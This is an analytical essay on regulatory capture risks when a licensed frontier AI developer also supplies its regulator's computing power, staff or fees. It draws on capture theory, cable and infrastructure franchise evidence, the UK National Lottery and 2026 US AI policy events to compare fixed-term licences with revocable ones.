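# Regulatory capture when a licensed AI firm also supplies its regulator's resources

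## Licences, regulators and what counts as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency that exists to control an industry for the public's benefit repeatedly acts for the industry's benefit instead. Political scientists and economists have studied it since the 1950s, mostly in transport, energy, banking and medicines. The problem takes an awkward form when a government licenses a firm for a fixed term and the same firm also supplies money, staff, computing power or software that the regulator needs for its work. When the licence expires, the regulator must judge a company whose loss would damage the regulator itself.

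Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few developers that build them, looks likely to produce regulators that get resources from the firms they license. Most of the people who understand these systems work for the companies that build them. The government bodies that test frontier models, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), need those companies' cooperation to see a model before its release. Several groups also want to require developers to hold a licence. No regulator appears to have had to decide yet whether to renew one, so most of the evidence on such decisions comes from older industries.

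### What a licence does

A licensing law forbids an activity to everyone, here the training or deployment of frontier AI, and lets a public authority lift the ban for applicants who meet its conditions. A company therefore has to satisfy the authority before it acts, whereas under ordinary liability law an injured party has to show harm afterwards. The conditions stay in force after the licence is granted, so the regulator can keep asking for reports and inspections. It can also revoke the licence, which is a larger sanction than most fines.

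A regulator can license a firm or approve a product. Aviation regulators do both. An airline needs an operating certificate, which depends on its maintenance, training and management, and each aircraft design needs its own type certificate. To approve an AI model, a regulator would likewise judge whether the model, with its safeguards, is safe enough to release. To license the developer, it would judge whether the company is fit to build such models at all, for instance how well it guards the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and whether it discloses incidents. A developer's licence can also cover models that the company uses internally and never releases. Refusing the licence would close the developer's frontier business, whereas refusing one model would only delay or block that product.

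A government could require a licence at more than one point. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, divides the work into setting up the hardware, training the model and deploying it. A law could require a single licence before development begins, with duties that apply throughout. It could require a separate licence at each stage, so Microsoft would need one for its data centres and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to deploy it. Or it could license deployment alone and refuse permission when the training was careless. Smith thinks rules for deployment alone would leave a gap, since a rival state could steal a model from a badly secured computing cluster during training. He does not discuss how long any of these licences should last.

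Duration matters because a licence can end by revocation or by expiry. The regulator must act to revoke a licence, and the firm can keep operating until it does. The US Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to give the licensee written notice and a chance to put things right before it starts proceedings, with exceptions for wilful breaches and public safety. A fixed-term licence expires unless the firm applies for renewal and shows that it still qualifies. In practice the difference is smaller, because the same Act keeps a licence for a continuing activity in force while a timely renewal application is pending, so a regulator can extend a licence simply by being slow to decide.

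### The theory of capture

Marver Bernstein, a political scientist, gave an early and influential account of capture in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He thought that agencies go through four phases as they age. During gestation, a long campaign for reform produces a statute. The young agency is zealous but inexperienced, and it faces an industry with better lawyers. By maturity, reformers and legislators have lost interest and only the regulated firms' representatives still turn up every week, so the agency comes to value good relations with them. In old age, it mostly protects the existing order in the industry. None of this requires bribery. However, many agencies have not followed this sequence, and the four phases give no way to predict which ones will.

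George Stigler, a Chicago economist, dropped the idea of decline and argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries want regulation from the start. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes his claim that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can give an industry things that are hard to get in the market, such as subsidies, barriers against newcomers, curbs on substitute products and fixed prices. In return, the industry provides votes and money. It prevails over the public because a few firms each gain a lot, whereas millions of customers each lose too little to have a reason to organise. One of Stigler's test cases was occupational licensing. On his view, a licence is itself one of the benefits an industry seeks, so one should expect established firms to ask for it.

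In a 1991 paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled regulatory capture as a regulator selling its silence. In their model, Congress oversees an agency, which oversees a monopoly firm. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high, but Congress does not. Congress therefore has to leave a low-cost firm some extra profit, called a rent, or the firm would pretend that its costs were high. Sometimes the agency obtains proof of the true costs. It cannot forge this proof, but it can hide it and claim to have learned nothing.

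A low-cost firm gains from concealment because it keeps its rent, R, and so it will spend up to R to get it. Paying an agency is inefficient, though. Jobs and favours cost more to give than they are worth to the recipient, and secrecy adds to the cost. If a benefit worth 1 to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ, the agency stays honest as long as its reward for disclosure, s, satisfies

s ≥ R / (1 + λ).

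Congress can pay a larger s, raise λ (for example, by banning gifts and restricting later employment in the industry), or shrink R by giving the firm weaker incentives to cut costs, which leaves less rent to protect. The last remedy makes regulation worse, so in this model the threat of capture harms the public even though no official ever takes a bribe.

The formula applies fairly well to licence renewals. The hidden evidence might be a failed safety test, and R is what the firm would lose if the result came out. A firm that already lends the regulator staff or computing power can be generous openly and legally, which amounts to a low λ. But Laffont and Tirole assumed that evidence is clear once somebody has it, and the results of AI model tests are often open to dispute, so a regulator can be lenient without hiding anything.

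By the 2000s many scholars diagnosed capture wherever an industry got something it liked. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued for a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which they edited. They define regulation as captured only when an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns the law or its application away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. Under Carpenter's test of evidence, the accuser must first state what the public interest required, in a form that others can dispute. The accuser must then prove that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and finally show that the industry intended this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

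Carpenter and Moss also distinguished weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less useful, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. Under strong capture, the influence does so much damage that the public would be better off with no regulation of the activity, or with a new policy and a new agency. Weak capture is therefore a reason to repair the agency rather than abolish or replace it, and most of what critics call capture is probably weak by this definition.

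### One renewal decision under four headings

A hypothetical case helps distinguish capture from things that resemble it. A developer called Tarn holds a five-year licence to train frontier models. During the term, it reported three serious incidents late. The regulator's staff recommend a two-year renewal with an outside monitor. The head of the regulator renews the licence for the full five years without a monitor.

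Suppose Tarn had filed a long submission arguing that the reporting rule was ambiguous and that a monitor would see its trade secrets. Suppose also that the regulator had published the submission, critics had answered it, and the regulator had given reasons for its decision. This would have been ordinary industry advice. It would have influenced the outcome, which might have been right or wrong, but an agency that refused to hear from the companies it regulates would know less about AI than it needs to.

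If the head of the agency had a job offer from Tarn, she would have a conflict of interest. The conflict would exist before she made the decision and regardless of what she decided, even if she had imposed the monitor. The remedy is simple, because she can step aside and let a colleague without a job offer decide.

Dependence is different again. Suppose the regulator runs all its model tests on computing power that Tarn provides and would need eighteen months to find another source. Replacing Tarn would also take money and interrupt testing. Nobody in the agency has a private interest in Tarn, and stepping aside would achieve nothing, since any official who took over the file would face the same problem. The head of the agency may even have a respectable reason for leniency, because without Tarn's computers she cannot test the other developers' models either. Once the agency is in this position,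 renewal on easy terms might be the better choice for the public that year. The agency's mistake was letting itself become dependent on Tarn in the first place.

An accuser would need more evidence to call the decision capture. They would need a standard for comparison, perhaps how the regulator treated other developers with similar records, and would have to show that it treated Tarn more leniently. They would also need evidence of what Tarn did, such as a message in which it hinted that it would "review" the computing arrangement if the regulator insisted on a monitor. Finally, they would have to show a pattern, because capture involves repeated redirection and a single lenient renewal doesn't establish that.

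Carpenter and Moss's definition requires intent, so it would exclude a case in which Tarn never made a threat and the regulator went easy on it out of fear. The public would be served just as badly, but stretching "capture" to cover this case would bring back the loose usage that Carpenter and Moss objected to. It seems better to keep the strict meaning and treat dependence as a separate problem that a government can measure and reduce without proving bad faith.

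### What experts said in 2024

The main empirical study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), predates the 2026 events. It draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers approached nobody who worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The study counts a policy outcome as capture if it is against the public interest and industry influence produced it, a definition close to Carpenter and Moss's.

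The experts most often named these channels of influence:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
| --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and measures policymakers discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Academic capture (shaping research that policymakers rely on) | 10 |
| Information management (selective sharing or withholding) | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
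| Media capture | 7 |

These figures count the interviews that mentioned each channel, so they measure how common a worry was, not how much the channel matters. The sample was small, and the researchers chose it partly for convenience. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, though many disliked the amount of industry influence. The interviewees also disagreed about what regulation should achieve. They gave 14 different goals, and only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview. Without an agreed goal, Carpenter's demand for a statement of the public interest is hard to meet.

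Wei and colleagues' full list has fifteen mechanisms, from lobbying to public relations. It includes the revolving door, in which people move between companies and government, but has no entry for a company that provides the regulator's budget or computing power. In the study, an underfunded agency is one possible result of capture. The interviews provide little evidence on whether such an agency might then turn to the companies it regulates for help.

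Most of the experts feared that capture would bring weak rules or none. Dickinson, by contrast, argues that special laws for new technologies entrench the largest companies, which help to write them, and that lawmakers should rely on general principles of contract, tort and criminal law. The two worries are compatible, because an established developer may want high barriers for newcomers and light duties for itself. A licensing system could deliver both by examining first-time applicants closely and renewing old licences with little scrutiny.

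AI may also be more exposed to capture than most industries. Smith points out that expertise in machine learning is concentrated in companies and universities and scarce in the federal government. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, adds that there are no agreed ways to measure some of the gravest risks, such as loss of control over a system. Whoever designs the measurements in effect decides what counts as dangerous. If government develops these methods with AI developers and relies on their figures, industry can influence how a seemingly neutral law works in practice. Khan also thinks a revolving door is close to unavoidable, because a credible evaluator has to hire people who have worked at frontier labs. An AI regulator would therefore start out more dependent on the industry than a bank regulator is on any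 particular bank, though this doesn't prove that capture will happen.

### Where frontier AI licensing stands in December 2026

No jurisdiction appears to issue fixed-term licences to frontier AI developers. This is clearest for the United States. Tam's *United States*, a November 2026 survey of the American rules, describes largely voluntary federal safeguards and several bills in Congress that have not become law. Some states have gone further, but through binding rules instead of licences. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety documents and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days, and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the maximum penalty for a large developer at $1 million per violation. New York's law takes effect in January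 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. A company that breaks such rules may have to pay a penalty, but it does not lose permission to build models because none is required.

Evidence from other countries is thinner. The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models without requiring a licence. Its certificates, which last at most four or five years, cover particular high-risk systems, not the developers of frontier models. China makes companies register many generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public, which is closer to approving a product than licensing a company.

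An executive order at the start of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for government review of new frontier models, the nearest thing to AI licensing in the United States. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that reviews last up to 30 days and focus on advanced cyber capabilities and other national-security concerns. Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Writers at the legal forum Just Security argue that the administration could not lawfully have imposed either without statutory authority.

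On 12 June the Commerce Department used an existing power to issue an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer in order to comply. It understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards, and said that other public models could already do what the jailbreak had revealed. This account comes from the company subject to the directive, which in the same statement supports a government power to block unsafe deployments, provided that it rests on a fair and transparent statutory process.

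Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a notice from Anthropic reproduced in Willison (2026). OpenAI had released its next model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of partners on 26 June, and said the government had requested this. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

Critics soon began calling this a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together did, because the White House now in effect decides when companies may release their models and who gets early access. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* and the Hyperdimensional newsletter post *What Should Be Done* use much the same label.

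The label is partly right. OpenAI behaved as though it needed permission, and requiring permission is a large part of what a licence does. Critics infer that OpenAI did so because of what had just happened to Anthropic, but the company's statement mentions only a request. The other features of a licence were missing, as there was no application or term, and the restrictions applied to individual models. The directive to Anthropic was more like a sudden suspension than a refusal to license. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that both restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiation.

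The secrecy is the more serious defect for the study of capture. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not release it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that it was still unpublished in mid-October and that the public still did not know even which models it covered. Outsiders who don't know the standard can't show that a decision departed from it. Officials could favour one developer, or delay its rival because of a grudge, and outsiders would lack the evidence to apply Carpenter's test.

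The proposals for a permanent system differ most on whether the government could block a model's release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has the expertise and capacity to do it. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a deployment, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The proposal therefore does not create a licence, and there would be no renewal decision for anyone to influence.

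Khan objects that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is not a gatekeeper, and that the deadline makes the system weakest when CAISI is busiest. That worry has some force, since Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls it too small for systematic assessment. Khan would prefer a missed deadline to trigger a limited extension. Anthropic's rival framework would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail a test. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

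Among these proposals the fullest licensing scheme comes from the campaign group ControlAI. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* asks Congress for an independent agency that would issue three kinds of licence:

- A training licence, for developers whose models pass 10^25 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used in training). Applicants would submit plans for managing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down.
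- A compute licence, for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are.
- An application licence, for companies that build products on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic where a product closely resembled one that already had a licence and added no significant capability.

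A separate board could order the shutdown of dangerous models. The agency's commissioners would serve staggered terms, but ControlAI does not propose how long licences should last or how they should be renewed. A developer would presumably keep its training licence until the regulator revoked it, and under ControlAI's suggested funding model, the developer's fees would help fund the regulator in the meantime.

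## How a licence's end date puts pressure on the regulator

ControlAI's scheme doesn't specify how long a licence lasts, so a legislature that adopted it would have to set a term or decide to do without one. Governments have made this choice many times for water systems, railways, cable television and lotteries. They typically give one company the right to serve an area for a fixed period, often 15 to 30 years, under a contract called a franchise or concession. The government can choose among several firms when it first awards the contract, but by the end of the term one firm has the equipment and the people who know how to run it, and refusing to renew has become expensive.

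### Competing for the licence

Until the late 1960s, most economists thought that a natural monopoly (a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than two) needed a regulator to hold its prices down. Harold Demsetz disputed this in "Why Regulate Utilities?" (1968). Crocker and Masten explain in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (1996) that he accepted that a single firm should run the network, but thought firms could compete beforehand for the right to run it. Under his proposal, the government would give the franchise to the firm that promised customers the lowest price. With enough bidders, the price would fall to a competitive level and nobody would need to regulate it.

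MIT's *Franchise Bidding and CATV*, a set of lecture slides, describes the auction as one in which the announced price falls until only one bidder is left. If three firms could supply cable television for $10, $12 and $15 a month per subscriber, the $12 firm would drop out just below $12, and the $10 firm would win at about that price. The government doesn't need to know any firm's costs, which removes the problem of hidden information at the centre of Laffont and Tirole's model. However, customers pay about what it would cost the runner-up to supply them, so they get a low price only if the second-cheapest firm also has low costs.

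The regulator risks little at the bidding stage. Nobody has built anything yet, a rejected bidder loses only what it spent on its bid, and other firms are waiting to take its place.

Williamson (1976), in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, answered Demsetz with the case of Oakland, California, which had held this kind of auction. In 1970 the city invited bids for a 15-year cable franchise and promised it to the firm with the lowest monthly fee for basic service. It left the price of a second tier of channels to later negotiation, so a firm could bid a low basic fee and hope to make up the difference on the second tier. The contract let the city claim damages for late construction or terminate the franchise. According to Crocker and Masten, the bidding was misleading and possibly deceptive, the two sides disagreed over price, quality and timing, and the city was unable or unwilling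 to take over the system and hand it to another operator. Oakland had to choose between regulating the company after all and accepting its monopoly.

Long contracts don't always go this badly. *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* examines London Underground's tender for a thirty-year contract to run and renew its power network, and finds none of Oakland's problems. But this evidence covers only the award, since the question of renewing the contract is put off for thirty years.

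### After the firm has invested

Once the winner has spent its money, the firm and the government are each vulnerable to the other. Cable under Oakland's streets is worth little anywhere else, which makes it what economists call a relationship-specific investment. The government could push the firm's price down to running costs, knowing that the firm can't take the cable away, so the firm wants a long contract before it builds. American cities in the nineteenth century gave gas, water and street railway companies contracts of 20 to 30 years, and sometimes 50, according to research that Crocker and Masten review. The government, for its part, worries that a water company will threaten to stop service, because nobody else could supply water the following week.

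No contract can cover everything that will happen in 30 years, so the two sides renegotiate, and by then there are no rival bidders. Guasch (2004), in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, studied more than 1,000 concessions that Latin American and Caribbean governments granted between 1985 and 2000. He counted a contract as renegotiated only if the parties made a significant change that the contract had not provided for, so scheduled price reviews did not count.

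| Group of concessions | Share renegotiated |
| --- | --- |
| All | 30% |
| All except telecommunications | 41.5% |
| Electricity | 9.7% |
| Transport | 54.7% |
| Water and sanitation | 74.4% |
| Regulatory agency in place | 17% |
| No regulatory agency | 61% |

The renegotiations came an average of 2.2 years after the award, and 85% came within four years, although the concessions were supposed to run for 15 to 30 years. Operators made 61% of the requests, governments made 26%, and the rest were joint. The results also favoured operators. Prices rose in 62% of the renegotiated contracts and fell in 19%, and in 69% the operator got more time to make the investments it had promised. In 38% it got a later end date, years before anyone had to decide on a renewal.

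Some of this renegotiation was reasonable, since a contract that nobody could ever change would be worse. But Guasch worries that a bidder who expects to renegotiate can promise almost anything, so the firm that is best at renegotiating may win the auction. Outside telecommunications, the parties renegotiated 46% of the contracts awarded by competitive bidding and only 8% of those that governments had agreed directly with one firm. Guasch's explanation is that the firms in direct deals had got generous terms at the outset and had less reason to renegotiate, so he doesn't count the lower rate in favour of such deals.

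Other data look similar. GI Hub, an infrastructure body set up by the G20, found that 33% of projects were renegotiated, on average 3.6 years after financing closed. It thinks the true rate is higher because many contracts still had years to run. The book chapter *Renegotiations* (2014) reports that by 2006 Chile's government had renegotiated 47 of the 50 concessions its public works ministry awarded between 1992 and 2005.

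Guasch thinks renegotiation was rarer in telecommunications and energy than in other sectors partly because they were more competitive, so a government could turn to another operator if one threatened to leave. Frontier AI also has several developers, and if one lost its licence, most of its customers could switch to another. On that basis, an AI regulator should be in a stronger position than a water regulator. But it would lose much of this advantage if it ran its tests on one developer's computers, because that developer would be the regulator's only supplier of computing for those tests, however many competitors it had.

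The gap between places with and without a regulatory agency is encouraging, but the agencies may not explain all of it. Governments that set up an agency before awarding contracts may also have written better contracts.

### As the end date approaches

*Oliver Williamson and asset specificity* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a dilemma in the last years of a contract. Suppose a French company has a 30-year contract to run an African water system. If the company doubts that the government will renew, it has reason to stop maintaining the pipes, since somebody else will own them when they fail. But if the government signals that renewal is safe, the company no longer fears a competitor and has reason to let the service slip.

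A frontier developer would probably face similar incentives. If it expected to lose its licence in a year, it would gain little from a long safety research programme or new data centre defences. If it was sure of renewal, it would be in no hurry to fix its incident reporting. A regulator can try to keep renewal uncertain but clearly dependent on conduct. That works only while the developer believes the regulator might refuse.

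Williamson thought that this belief would usually be weak, because a newcomer can't bid on equal terms with an incumbent, partly because of the physical network. Suppose the incumbent spends $6 a month per subscriber on running its cable system and originally needed another $4 to pay for building it. A rival could run the same system for $5, so the rival would be the better choice if it could buy the network at a fair price. But the incumbent kept the accounts and can claim that the network is worth more than it is, which a city can't easily check. If the rival has to build its own network, it needs $9 a month. The incumbent has already paid for its network, so it can bid as low as $6 and win easily. MIT's slides describe both tactics, overpricing the assets and bidding down to running costs, as barriers to a more efficient entrant.

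Knowledge is even harder to transfer. Over 15 years the incumbent's staff learn the quirks of the equipment and how to work with each other and with the city's officials. A rival can offer them jobs, but they may not want to move, and a team that splits up loses some of its knowledge. Much of a leading AI developer's advantage over a competent one is presumably this kind of knowledge, so a regulator that refused to renew a developer's licence could not expect anyone else to run its models equally well from the first day.

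The regulator also has to prepare for a possible refusal well before a licence ends. Tarn, the hypothetical developer in the earlier example, had a five-year licence and supplied computing power that the regulator needed eighteen months to replace. If the regulator has not started looking for another supplier by the middle of the fourth year, refusing to renew the licence will leave a gap in its testing. It can still refuse, but by waiting it has made refusal harder without taking any formal decision.

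### What happened at actual renewals

The largest body of evidence comes from American cable television. Zupan (1989), in *Cable Franchise Renewals*, asked whether incumbents exploit their position when a contract comes up for renewal. Crocker and Masten report that he found only 7 of 3,516 communities with cable did not renew with the incumbent, a replacement rate of 0.2%.

A rate that low might mean that incumbents were impossible to dislodge, or that most had done a decent job. Zupan therefore compared the terms of 59 renewals with those of 66 new franchises from the same period, reasoning that a firm would give a captive city a worse deal. Only two of six contract terms, the number of channels and the price of the leading pay tier, differed significantly. Zupan concluded that bad behaviour at renewal may be the exception. He credited penalty clauses, the companies' concern for their reputation,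 the cities' bargaining power and the threat that a city might run the system itself.

This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Oakland. Crocker and Masten are more cautious, partly because neither Zupan nor Robin Prager, who ran similar studies, could compare franchising with ordinary regulation of the same service. In one of Prager's surveys, more than 20% of communities reported serious trouble such as major disputes, delays or poor quality, but she still judged the overall experience favourable. Without that comparison, it is hard to say whether 20% is high.

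Another of Zupan's results is more relevant to firms that supply their regulators. Cable companies often offered local governments extras, including free connections for public buildings, community programming and a share of revenue, and subscribers in those places paid significantly higher prices. Some of the extras may well have been worth having, but the officials who chose the company received part of the benefit while its customers paid for it.

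The low rate of replacement also has legal causes. Kitsap County's *Cable Franchise Renewal Fact Sheet* explains that the renewal process in the Cable Act of 1984 is meant partly to protect the incumbent's rights. In the formal version of that process, the city asks only the incumbent for a proposal and holds no competition, according to a document from the City of Dover, New Hampshire. Some contracts, such as Verisign's agreement to run the .com domain, go further and promise renewal unless the operator commits a serious breach.

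American cities usually decided whether the existing cable company deserved another term, rather than holding the contest between bidders that Demsetz had proposed. An AI regulator would face much the same question, since it would have no reason to license only one developer. A refusal on these terms can hold up in court. When the city of Sturgis rejected a cable company's renewal proposal, the company sued and lost, and Judge Kennedy upheld that result on appeal in *Union CATV, Inc*.

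The UK National Lottery is the best-known recent case of an incumbent losing a licence competition. Camelot had run the lottery since 1994 and won two further licences. In March 2022 the Gambling Commission chose a rival, Allwyn, from four applicants for the next ten-year licence. Camelot sued, which automatically stopped the Commission from completing the award. In June the High Court lifted that suspension, and Camelot later dropped its appeal. Allwyn took over in February 2024.

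The Commission replaced an incumbent of nearly thirty years on an exclusive licence worth billions of pounds in sales, but it needed favourable conditions to do so. Allwyn's group already ran lotteries in several other European countries, so Camelot was not the only company with the know-how. Allwyn also bought Camelot's UK business in early 2023, a year before the handover, which gave it the staff and systems that Williamson thought a newcomer would struggle to acquire. The Commission also does not appear to have relied on Camelot for staff or computers.

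In an earlier round, in 2000, the lottery's regulator at the time rejected both bids but kept negotiating only with Richard Branson's People's Lottery. Camelot challenged this in the High Court and won, the head of the regulator resigned, and by December Camelot had the licence. The regulator also extended the licence that Camelot finally lost well past its original end date of 2019. The lottery shows that a regulator can refuse an incumbent when a capable replacement is ready and the procedure can survive a lawsuit, but it is weak evidence that regulators usually will.

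### What a renewal is worth

Imagine a developer that would earn $2 billion a year more with its licence than without it, for a further term of five years. Money that arrives later is worth less today, and at a discount rate of 10% the value in billions of dollars is

V = 2/1.1 + 2/1.1² + 2/1.1³ + 2/1.1⁴ + 2/1.1⁵ ≈ 7.6.

Anything that raises the chance of renewal by five percentage points, say from 80% to 85%, is then worth 0.05 × $7.6 billion, or about $380 million. Third Way put CAISI's annual budget at $15 million, so $380 million would cover about 25 years of its spending.

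The $380 million measures the developer's incentive and does not predict what it will spend. Most companies would never offer a bribe, and any that considered it would have to weigh the risk of prison and scandal. A developer also cannot simply buy a five-percentage-point increase in its chance of renewal. It might raise its chances most by having fewer incidents and reporting them on time, which is what the public wants from it. But with this much at stake, much smaller sums also make sense. A gift of computing power that cost the developer $20 million would exceed CAISI's whole budget, and it would pay for itself if it raised the chance of renewal by little more than a quarter of a percentage point.

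The same arithmetic can be used in Laffont and Tirole's condition for an honest agency. Suppose an official holds a failed test result that would cut the chance of renewal by five percentage points. The firm gains $380 million (R) if the official stays silent. Even if the firm has to spend two dollars to deliver one dollar's worth of favours (λ = 1), the official's reward for disclosure would have to be at least $190 million. No government pays that much, so governments have to rely on other protections, such as letting several people see the result.

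The incentive grows as the end date comes nearer, though discounting alone makes it grow only gradually:

| Time before the new term begins | Value of five percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| 5 years | $235 million |
| 3 years | $285 million |
| 1 year | $345 million |
| None | $380 million |

A developer therefore has good reason to cultivate the regulator from the first year, well before anyone is watching for it. These figures may be too low, because a developer that wins renewal is also the incumbent at the next one. If it then had a 90% chance of renewal each time, and a refused developer could never return, the renewal would be worth about $17 billion, and raising the chance of getting it by five percentage points would be worth about $860 million. But the $2 billion a year is an assumption, and a developer has less at stake if it loses money or could earn nearly as much by selling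 older models.

### Expiry compared with revocation

An indefinite licence that the regulator can revoke for cause would remove the single day on which billions of dollars depend on one decision, but the developer would have as much reason as before to make itself useful to the regulator. At the same discount rate, $2 billion a year for ever is worth $20 billion. A 1% risk of revocation every year lowers this to about $18.2 billion, so a developer that could eliminate the risk would gain about $1.8 billion.

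The argument for expiry is that it strengthens the regulator's position by default, because revocation requires officials to act first and they may not want to. Oakland had a contractual right to terminate and did not use it. Reopening a franchise is costly and embarrassing for a government, according to MIT's slides. When a licence expires, the developer has to make the case for renewal, and the regulator can ask for improvements it could not have imposed mid-term.

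Expiry also lets a regulator act on things it knows but could not prove. *Contestable Licensing* (Neeman and Orosel, 2004) models a monopoly whose quality is "observable but not verifiable", meaning that everyone can see that the service is poor but no one could prove it in court. AI regulators will often be in this position. Evasive answers, or the departure of a developer's best security engineers, may worry the regulator's staff without amounting to a breach. The staff could consider such signs when deciding whether to renew a licence, whereas an attempt to revoke it on those grounds would probably fail. However, this discretion also makes it easier to favour a friend or punish a critic, and a court might require proof even for a refusal to renew.

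Neeman and Orosel's scheme has no end date. A firm keeps its exclusive licence until another firm offers to pay more for it, which produces efficient results in their model. The incumbent can always be replaced but never faces a known last day, which addresses the asset-stripping problem. The scheme doesn't carry over well to frontier AI. Several developers would hold licences at once, so none would have to displace another, and a firm's willingness to pay is little evidence of its safety.

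An end date also helps when a regulator depends on its licensee, because it forces the agency to make a decision and give reasons. Under an indefinite licence, an agency that could not manage without Tarn's computers would just never revoke Tarn's licence, and outsiders would see nothing unusual. With an end date, the agency may still renew on easy terms, but critics can compare the decision with its treatment of other developers. On balance, a fixed term looks better than an indefinite one, provided that the regulator could carry out a refusal to renew. If it can't, its threat to refuse is empty, and the end date mostly gives the developer a deadline to prepare for.

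### When models last only months

AI developers replace their leading models within months, whereas cable and water pipes stay in the ground for decades. A five-year AI licence would therefore cover several generations of models, and most of the evidence at renewal would concern models that few people still use. A failed test from the first year would be weak evidence about the current model. The developer's habits, such as whether it reports incidents promptly and guards its weights, should last longer and would probably be a better basis for the renewal decision.

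The licence's conditions would also go out of date. The parties to the concessions Guasch studied reopened their contracts after about two years, even though technology changes slowly in those industries. An AI licence that set thresholds for particular capabilities or tests might need revision within the first year, and the regulator would negotiate every revision with the incumbent. Much of the pressure on the regulator would then come throughout the term instead of near its end, through technical amendments that attract less attention than a renewal.

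The case for long terms is weaker, however. Crocker and Masten cite Paul Joskow's study of 277 contracts between coal mines and American power companies, which found that the parties signed longer contracts when they had invested in assets tied to each other. A data centre isn't tied to one developer. If Tarn lost its licence, another developer could rent the same chips, so Tarn and its lenders would not need a 30-year promise before building. A term of two or three years might be enough, but it would keep the regulator almost permanently occupied with renewals.

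A government could go further and license each model separately. If the developer in the calculation released a new model every six months and needed approval for each, the $380 million would be split across ten decisions, each worth less than $50 million. The regulator could refuse one approval without threatening the company's existence. But the regulator would have to resist pressure ten times, often in a hurry, and a developer that supplied its testing equipment would be negotiating with it all year round.

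Short product cycles also make delays matter more. A developer earning $2 billion a year under its licence would lose about $500 million in a three-month gap, and possibly more if customers moved to a rival's newer model and stayed. Camelot could keep selling tickets during months in court, but a developer without permission to release its next model might find that model obsolete before the judgment arrived. It would therefore have a strong reason to settle on whatever terms the regulator offered. If the old licence continued during the dispute, the developer would have the advantage, because it could keep releasing new models under conditions the regulator had written for old ones.

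## When the licensee pays for the regulator

A regulator that relies on a developer's payments loses income if it refuses to renew that developer's licence. How much it loses depends on how it collects the money. Regulators commonly charge the firms they regulate. According to the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, half of all regulators have no income except fees, and this is most common in the water sector. Payment by itself is therefore weak evidence of capture. It matters more whether a firm can stop paying, or pay a different regulator instead, and still operate.

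### Which payments a firm can withhold

Some regulators charge a firm each time it applies for something, and others bill it regularly. ACUS (2023), a US federal agency that studies how other agencies work, makes this distinction and adds that some agencies are funded entirely by such fees.

A developer that needs approval to release a model must pay the application fee, so it has little leverage over the regulator from threatening to withhold it. However, the regulator's income rises and falls with the number of applications, which gives it a reason to keep applicants happy. American drug companies pay fees of this kind. The Congressional Research Service (2019) mentions critics' concern that growing reliance on fees could shift the incentives of agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration.

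A levy is a compulsory charge that the law sets for every licensee. A firm that doesn't pay is in breach, and it can escape the charge only by giving up the licensed activity. Levies can still be hard to collect because, as GAO, the audit office of Congress, points out, an agency cannot always withhold its services until a firm pays. For example, a safety inspector can't reasonably stop inspecting a reactor because its operator hasn't paid.

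If a member of a voluntary association dislikes a decision, it can resign and stop paying dues. If the law requires membership, the payments work like a levy, even if the association calls them dues.

Some firms can also choose their regulator, as American banks do when they decide between a state and a national charter. A bank has to pay its supervisor, but it can switch to another and take its fees with it.

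| Payment | Can the firm stop paying and keep operating? | Can it take the money to another regulator? |
|---|---|---|
| Application fee | Only until it needs a new approval | Only if it has a choice of regulator |
| Levy set by law | No | No |
| Dues, voluntary membership | Yes | Yes, or to none |
| Dues, compulsory membership | No | Only if a rival association exists |
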